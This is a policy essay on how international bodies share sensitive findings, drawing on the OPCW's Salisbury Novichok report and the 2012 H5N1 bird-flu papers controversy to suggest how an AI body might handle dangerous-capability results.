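Governments may prefer a simpler line. The American order of June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's most advanced models also covered the company's foreign employees, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Some of those employees had presumably helped build the models and knew far more about them than most of the Americans still allowed to use them.

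## The nerve agent report given to all members of the OPCW

The Security Council and the IAEA kept nuclear weapon documents from most of their members. By contrast, in April 2018 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sent a classified report on a chemical weapon to all its members, including Russia, the state accused of using it. The OPCW oversees the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. Its 193 members also include the United States, China, Iran and Syria, and only four states are not members.

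### What the two versions contained

On 4 March 2018, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer convicted of espionage, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. A police officer was also hospitalised. British government chemists identified the poison as a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had secretly developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement, and asked the OPCW to check the identification.

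An OPCW team took blood from the three victims and collected samples from places where traces of the poison might remain. Two laboratories analysed the blood and two others analysed the other samples. OPCW's *Summary of the Report on Activities Carried Out* (2018), which is public, is less than two pages long. It confirms Britain's finding about the identity of "the toxic chemical" and describes the chemical as very pure. It doesn't use the word Novichok or give the chemical's name or structure (the arrangement of its atoms).

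The full classified report gave the agent's name and structure. Britain's ambassador to the OPCW told its Executive Council, a smaller governing body of member states, that the report also explained in detail how the team had guarded the samples from collection to analysis (Wilson, 2018, *OPCW Executive Council meeting*). This helped members judge whether anyone could have tampered with them. The report did not identify the country or laboratory that had made the agent. Britain relied on its own intelligence and on Russia's record of assassinations for that.

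Even the classified report left some things out. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018) explains that members do not receive the laboratories' own full reports because the OPCW wants to protect their identity. Russia had asked which laboratories would do the work and who led the team. According to McLeish's *The Skripal case*, the director-general answered that the OPCW disclosed team members' names only to the country they were visiting.

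This was tiered disclosure, but every member, including Norway and Russia, could read the same text. The Security Council, by contrast, had given its members unequal access to the Iraqi declaration.

### Why Britain wanted Russia to have the report

The OPCW sent the report to Britain, which had requested the investigation, and sent it to the other members only because Britain asked it to. So the first premise of the argument against universal bodies was false here as well, and Britain could have shown the report only to its allies.

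Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, said in *Salisbury incident* that Britain wanted every member to have the full text, "including Russia", for transparency and because it had nothing to hide. Britain probably also wanted to persuade governments that had not taken sides, such as Panama's, which urged Britain and Russia to talk to each other. Britain's closest partners needed little persuading, and the European Union had recalled its ambassador from Moscow in March, before the laboratories reported. A detailed report from an international body gave the undecided governments stronger evidence than Britain's own statements.

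Leaving Russia out would have weakened that effect, because Russia could have complained that its accuser was hiding the evidence. Russia had already insisted that it would accept only an investigation it took part in. Its proposal for a joint inquiry had won just six votes in the Executive Council on 4 April.

The report did not persuade Russia. On 14 April, two days after the summary appeared, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov claimed to be quoting a confidential report from a Swiss laboratory. He said the laboratory had found traces of a different chemical, BZ, which Western armies had once stocked. The OPCW's director-general replied that the organisation had put a related substance into a control sample, as it routinely does to check laboratories' work, and that the control sample had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. The Swiss delegation doubted that the quotation was genuine.

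Lavrov attributed his information to the laboratory, but the classified report also recorded the control sample. He may therefore have taken the detail from the copy Britain had arranged for Russia to receive. If so, a rival used a shared finding to mislead the public, a harm missing from the argument against universal bodies. The other members could at least check the director-general's explanation against their own copies.

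### How the agents came to be on a public list

The Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical to harm people, so Novichoks were illegal from the start. It also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what members must declare and what inspectors check. Schedule 1, the strictest, covers chemicals with few uses except as weapons. A member that produces these chemicals must describe the facility to the OPCW and accept inspections.

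Novichoks were missing from the lists because Western governments had kept quiet about them. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020), in *Updating the CWC*, explain that these governments knew of the agents by the 1990s but feared that publicity would help others make them. They also worried about exposing their sources and methods, which would show Russia what Western intelligence could do.

By 2018 the secret was much less valuable. Newspapers had mentioned the agents since 1991, and a former chemist in the Soviet programme had published structures in 2009. The OPCW's *Request for Information from States Parties on New Types of Nerve Agents* (2018) acknowledges that the structure of the Salisbury agent had already appeared in open literature, and that scientific magazines with an international readership were now speculating about the agent. Britain had also openly told the OPCW what it believed about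 the Russian programme.

In October 2018, Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia submitted its own proposal in November, although it denied ever developing such agents. Two of the proposal's five parts were narrower versions of the Western entries, and another covered one further Novichok. Russia also wanted to list some agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War but never made into weapons. Members could not agree whether the fifth group of chemicals in Russia's proposal met the conditions for Schedule 1.

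The Executive Council endorsed the Western proposal in January 2019 and declined to endorse Russia's in February. CBW Events (2019) reports that in April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the annual conference of all members. Russia offered to merge the two, but the Western sponsors refused. In September, Russia dropped the disputed fifth group from its proposal.

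On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals by consensus. According to CBW Events' *Conclusion of the general debate and the Schedule amendment decision(s)* (2019), this took only a few seconds and delegates applauded. It was the first change to the lists since the Convention took effect in 1997.

Members had good reason to accept publication by then. Anyone with a serious interest could already find the structures, so leaving them off the lists protected little. Listing them would bring the agents under declaration and inspection. The OPCW could also add them to the database its inspectors use to recognise chemicals, and later did.

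A control list also has to be public to work well, because companies must read it to comply. The OPCW did not publish the details of Russia's proposal, but they came out in August 2019, when the US Commerce Department asked companies how the new entries would affect them.

Russia may also have given up very little. The new rules do not require a country to declare a facility that it has already dismantled. In April 2018, Russia announced that it would demolish the institute where former Soviet scientists say Novichoks were developed. If it finished the demolition before the listing took effect in June 2020, it would never have to declare the site.

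Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, calls the agreement a "temporary island of cooperation". Two days later, the same conference split 106 to 19 over a budget that would help pay for investigations into who had used chemical weapons in Syria, with Russia and China voting against it. Listing the agents did not end Novichok attacks either. Kelle describes how the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with one in August 2020, two months after the new entries took effect.

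### Identifying a weapon and explaining how to make it

A chemical structure identifies a substance without explaining how to produce it. A well-equipped state laboratory could use the structure as a target, but few beginners could make the substance from it.

Britain and Russia disagreed about how much protection this gives. A Russian defence ministry chemist told the Executive Council that any modern laboratory with the right equipment and staff could make such agents from published information. Britain thought it unlikely that anyone but a state could make and use them. Each claim suited the government that made it, because Russia is a less obvious suspect if many others could have produced the poison. POST's *Chemical Weapons*, a briefing from the British parliament's science office, gives some support to the British view, noting that many details about Novichoks "remain protected or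 unknown" although some information is public.

Identifying an agent can still do harm. Published accounts of Novichoks disagreed about their structures, so an official identification could help a reader decide which account to trust. The inspectors who examined Libya's nuclear drawings avoided giving a clear verdict for a similar reason. But identifying an agent does less harm than sharing a tested production method, and in this case it had a large benefit, because laboratories need to know what an agent is to detect it and inspectors need to know what to look for.

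### How much the case proves about AI findings

Britain gave a classified finding about a chemical weapon to a body that includes several of its rivals. Someone arguing against universal bodies can reply that Russia had nothing to learn from it. Wilson told the Council that Russia had produced and stockpiled small quantities of Novichoks within the previous decade. If that is true, the report did not help Russia make them, just as Iraq's unfinished bomb design added nothing to Russia's nuclear arsenal.

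This reply does not cover the other recipients. Syria, which many members accused of using chemical weapons against its own people, was entitled to the same report. *Syria and Salisbury*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions that American, British and French forces struck Syrian chemical installations hours before Lavrov made his claim about BZ. Britain had therefore asked the OPCW to send the report to a country that Britain itself attacked about two days later. Nobody had accused Syria of possessing Novichoks, so prior knowledge cannot explain why Britain thought this acceptable. A better explanation is that the nerve agent's structure was already public and the report was not a set of instructions.

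A better reply for the defender is that Britain was exposing what it believed to be a Russian weapon, not a capability of its own, and wanted the whole world to know. The holders of the Iraqi and Libyan documents weren't disclosing their own capabilities either. The closest AI case is a government testing another country's model, or tracing a cyberattack to one. That government may gain from informing every state, including its rival.

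The public summary is like a headline judgement, and the account of how the team handled the samples is like a method description. In June 2018 the same agent poisoned two people in nearby Amesbury, one of whom died, and the OPCW again issued a public summary and a classified report. The Amesbury summary gave the agent's purity as 97–98%, which is like an aggregate result.

The nerve agent's name and structure are harder to classify, but they most resemble a headline judgement that names a specific threat, such as a finding that a model can help people make one particular agent. This is close to the one kind of headline that the Frontier Model Forum would keep private. The Salisbury report suggests that a universal body can sometimes circulate even this kind of finding in confidence, at least when the threat has already been described in public.

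The nerve agent report is no argument for circulating hazardous detail, such as a model's correct answers about how to produce a weapon. The OPCW's investigators had to recognise the agent, not make it, so their report did not need to include production methods.

AI could also make naming a nerve agent more dangerous than it was in 2018. Naming one is relatively safe only while the remaining steps to a finished weapon are difficult. If a model could guide a beginner through those steps, a universal body would have to treat the name itself as hazardous information.

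## The failed plan to restrict the bird flu papers of 2012

Britain could let all OPCW members read the Salisbury report partly because it did not explain how to make the nerve agent. More than six years earlier, an American advisory board reviewed two scientific papers that did explain how to make a dangerous modified bird flu virus. It recommended a form of tiered disclosure, with the conclusions open to everyone and the methods only to selected people. The US government accepted the plan in December 2011 and abandoned it about three months later.

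### The two studies and the board's first advice

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people but often kills those it infects. Nearly everyone who catches it has been in close contact with poultry. *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, counts 615 confirmed human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013. Until 2011, scientists did not know whether the strain could ever spread easily between mammals.

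Two research teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) modified the bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier led one team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Health officials needed to know about the results because a natural version of the virus might one day start a pandemic, but someone who repeated the work might start one deliberately.

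In October 2011 the manuscripts went to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the US government. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, they came with instructions to destroy them after review. After more than five weeks, the board advised the journals to publish the conclusions but to share the methods and data only with approved scientists and health officials. This was the first such restriction it had recommended since it first met in 2005. In a statement published in January 2012 and reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), the members wrote that they were unanimous.

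The conclusion that H5N1 could adapt to mammals was a headline judgement. Publishing it still posed what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, but the board thought the world needed the warning. The methods were hazardous detail because they explained how to make the adapted virus, whereas the description of methods in an AI test is usually harmless.

The advice was not binding, and the government had no power over the journals. CTV News reports that the authors and the journals reluctantly agreed to follow the advice, on condition that somebody set up a system for passing the omitted parts to health authorities and other flu researchers. The government announced on 20 December that it was working on such a system.

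### Why nobody built the system

The government promised access to people with a "legitimate need", but somebody had to decide who qualified. When the Security Council edited Iraq's declaration, it could divide its fifteen members by whether they had nuclear weapons, but no similar test existed for flu laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service, there was also no organisation responsible for storing the material, assessing new applicants or punishing recipients who passed it on. The journals could not easily take on these jobs, since their business is distributing information. The editors of *Nature* later said they would not consider restricting access to any paper in future, while the editors of *Science* favoured an international system for giving access to those who needed to know.

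Keeping the methods secret would also have been hard. The Erasmus Medical Center said in December 2011 that confidentiality was "almost impossible" because the data had to go to hundreds of researchers and governments (WHQR, 2011). The centre was defending its own researcher's freedom to publish, but a simple calculation supports its claim. If each of 300 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking the methods (both figures are invented), the chance of at least one leak would be about 95%.

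Experts who met at the World Health Organization (WHO) in February 2012 also thought that knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing parts, because neither team had used new techniques. This is a good reason to think that redaction would not stop a skilled state laboratory, but a weaker reason to publish everything, since less skilled people might still need the full instructions.

Export law created a further problem, which the board had apparently not foreseen. American rules normally exempt basic research, but only if scientists share the results openly. WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012) explains that the two teams lost the exemption when they agreed to limited distribution. Restricting the methods therefore made it illegal to send them abroad without a licence. Even showing them to a foreign scientist inside the United States can count as an export.

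Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that freedom-of-information laws in other countries were one reason the US government could not quickly set up a system of selective release. Presumably a health ministry that received the methods might have had to give them to any journalist who asked. The US government's official way to restrict research it funds is to classify it, but classification would have shut out most of the foreign officials the system was intended for.

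### What was owed to the countries that supplied the virus

Fouchier and Kawaoka had received their virus samples through a WHO laboratory network that depends on affected countries to send samples. Those countries had complained for years that they supplied the viruses while others got the benefits. In May 2011, after difficult negotiations, all WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. It puts sharing viruses and sharing the resulting benefits "on equal footing", and under it laboratories are to collaborate with scientists in the country a virus came from.

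On 30 December, ten days after the American announcement, the WHO warned that the research must not undermine this agreement. The supplying countries' legal claim was not strong. The two teams had obtained their samples before negotiations on the agreement began, and the WHO did not say that the agreement entitled every member to the full methods.

Their practical position was much stronger, because they could stop sending samples. Redaction sounded like withholding to officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers. *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) reports that an NIH official later wrote that removing details could make the United States appear to be keeping vital health information from the regions most at risk. Those regions needed American research, but the United States needed their cooperation just as much,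 because they would probably see a dangerous natural strain first.

An AI body could face the same claim. A country that reports an AI agent's attack on its hospitals, or lends experts to test a model in its language, has contributed something the findings depend on. It may well object if the findings go only to the countries that build the models.

### The meeting in Geneva

The WHO, which almost every state belongs to, invited 22 people to meet in Geneva on 16 and 17 February 2012. The organiser, quoted by CIDRAP News, said most had played some part in the research or in supplying the original viruses, or might help carry out a solution. The group included representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read both the full and redacted versions of the papers under tight security.

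They agreed that redacting these two papers was not viable, because health officials urgently needed the information. From a public health perspective they preferred full publication, but only after a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of laboratory safety. They also noted that the world might need a system for selective access in future.

The agreement was not unanimous. CIDRAP News' *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that had funded the work, did not support publishing in full. Most of those present were flu researchers, who had more to gain from open publication than security specialists did.

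The meeting is also evidence that a universal body can handle hazardous detail. Less than two months after the American announcement, the WHO had shown the full papers to a small international group, in effect a restricted technical committee, which then gave advice that every WHO member could read. This was feasible because 22 people in one building were enough to judge the papers. But laboratories all over the world would have needed to receive and keep the details to look for dangerous changes in wild viruses.

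### The board changes its advice

The board met again in private on 29 and 30 March to consider revised manuscripts. The authors had clarified, among other things, that their viruses were not necessarily lethal to the ferrets, which some earlier readers had not understood. The members also heard unpublished evidence about how the virus was evolving in nature and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications.

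According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to do harm in the near term, the data could improve the monitoring of wild viruses, and secrecy could damage international cooperation. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would enable misuse. They also doubted the paper would help much soon, because existing monitoring was too weak to catch a dangerous strain before it spread.

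If the minority was right about monitoring, few laboratories could have used the details immediately, so the list of recipients could have been shorter and there could have been fewer leaks. The majority's case for publishing rested partly on reaching as many laboratories as possible, which is the hardest thing for a system of selective sharing to do.

The twelve experts who voted for full publication no longer had the option they had first recommended, so their vote does not show that they had come to think full publication was best. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, told the American broadcaster NPR that officials had ruled out a system "for only some people and not others". Scientific American reports that Keim and several others would still have preferred controlled access. Both the majority and the minority urged the government to develop a way to share sensitive findings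 selectively.

Michael Osterholm, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, complained that the NIH had arranged a one-sided meeting. The NIH denied this and pointed out that he had not commented on the draft agenda. CIDRAP News, which reported the exchange, belongs to the research centre that Osterholm directed. The outcome suited the NIH, which had paid for the research and ran the board. Imperiale, who receives NIH funding, admitted it had crossed his mind that his vote could affect that funding, but said he followed his conscience.

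### The Dutch export licence

The US health secretary and Collins accepted the new advice on 20 April, but that settled the matter only for Kawaoka's paper. Fouchier had done his work in the Netherlands and wanted to publish in an American journal. The Dutch government insisted that he needed an export licence to send the details outside the European Union. Officials saw the licence as the only instrument they had, according to a timeline from UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office.

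Fouchier first planned to publish without a Dutch export licence. CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study* quotes a Dutch official's warning that this could mean up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines. He then applied under protest, and the government granted the licence on 27 April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

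The Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. In September 2013 a Dutch court held that the government had been right to require a licence. An appeal court annulled that judgment in 2015. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) explains that the judges thought the lower court should never have taken the case, because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. So after three years the courts had not settled whether a government may require a licence for publishing such research.

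### Whether selective access was impossible or only late

One reading of the affair is that selective access cannot work in a worldwide scientific community. Too many people need the details, their countries have different laws, and those left out have reason to stop cooperating. The American government failed despite having money, expertise and a strong motive.

The plan may instead have failed because it started far too late. The government announced it on 20 December 2011, and the board met to reconsider 100 days later. In that time officials would have had to agree on recipients, build a secure system and obtain exemptions from the laws of many countries. By then the full papers had gone to the journals' reviewers, the board's 22 voting members and about two dozen other officials and advisers. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September, before the board saw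 anything.

The lateness was avoidable. In 2007 the board had advised the government to prepare ways of communicating sensitive research, including restricted publication. A national panel had singled out this type of experiment for close scrutiny in 2004. Yet the Congressional Research Service says that the NIH did not know how sensitive the results were until the teams submitted their papers.

The second reading fits the documents better. The experts in Geneva said that a system was not feasible "in the very short term", and the Congressional Research Service suggested in 2013 that enough federal investment might overcome the obstacles, noting that the government already vets researchers who want to handle certain dangerous microbes. However, nobody in this case showed that a worldwide system would work if started early enough. The 2007 advice went largely unheeded because scientists resisted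 cumbersome new rules, and an earlier attempt to build the system might have met the same resistance.

### What an AI body could arrange beforehand

An AI body would have an advantage over the flu researchers because dangerous-capability tests are designed to find danger, so everyone involved knows beforehand that the result may be sensitive. The testers could agree in writing who will receive each layer of the finding before anyone writes a paper or gives a talk. They would also give up less by restricting results, since companies and safety institutes already keep many of their results private, whereas academic scientists depend on publishing.

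The body could also choose in advance its readers and the person who admits and removes them. If it needed the details only to judge a finding, a group the size of the Geneva meeting might be enough. These readers could study the details in one secure place and take nothing away, so no national ministry would hold a copy that journalists could request.

A reading room would not remove the need for export licences, but the holder could apply for them before the test. For the board's March meeting, the American and Dutch authorities let its foreign experts read the revised manuscripts on paper, provided they handed them back. This suggests that governments will grant such licences for a short list of readers.

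It could also settle what countries receive in return for their reports and experts. Promising them the headline judgement, the aggregate result and help with repairs would give them something useful. It would be a mistake to promise the hazardous detail, because any state could then obtain it by contributing something.

The body still could not make a government grant a licence, and a new government might refuse what the last one had approved. The Dutch case involved two friendly countries and a paper that American officials had already cleared. A refusal would be more likely for a rival country's laboratory or a company under strict security laws.

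Access rules also could not stop outsiders from rediscovering a technique. If testers draw out a dangerous capability by combining public methods, other skilled people may try the same combination. The body could at most delay them, and it would not know for how long.

An international AI body may also be unable to control how many people need the details of a weakness. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can usually fix a weakness for all its users at once. Once people have downloaded a model, thousands of organisations may be running their own copies, and each would have to make the fix itself. If the fix cannot be explained without revealing the weakness, the body would have the same problem as the flu researchers, however early it had written its rules.
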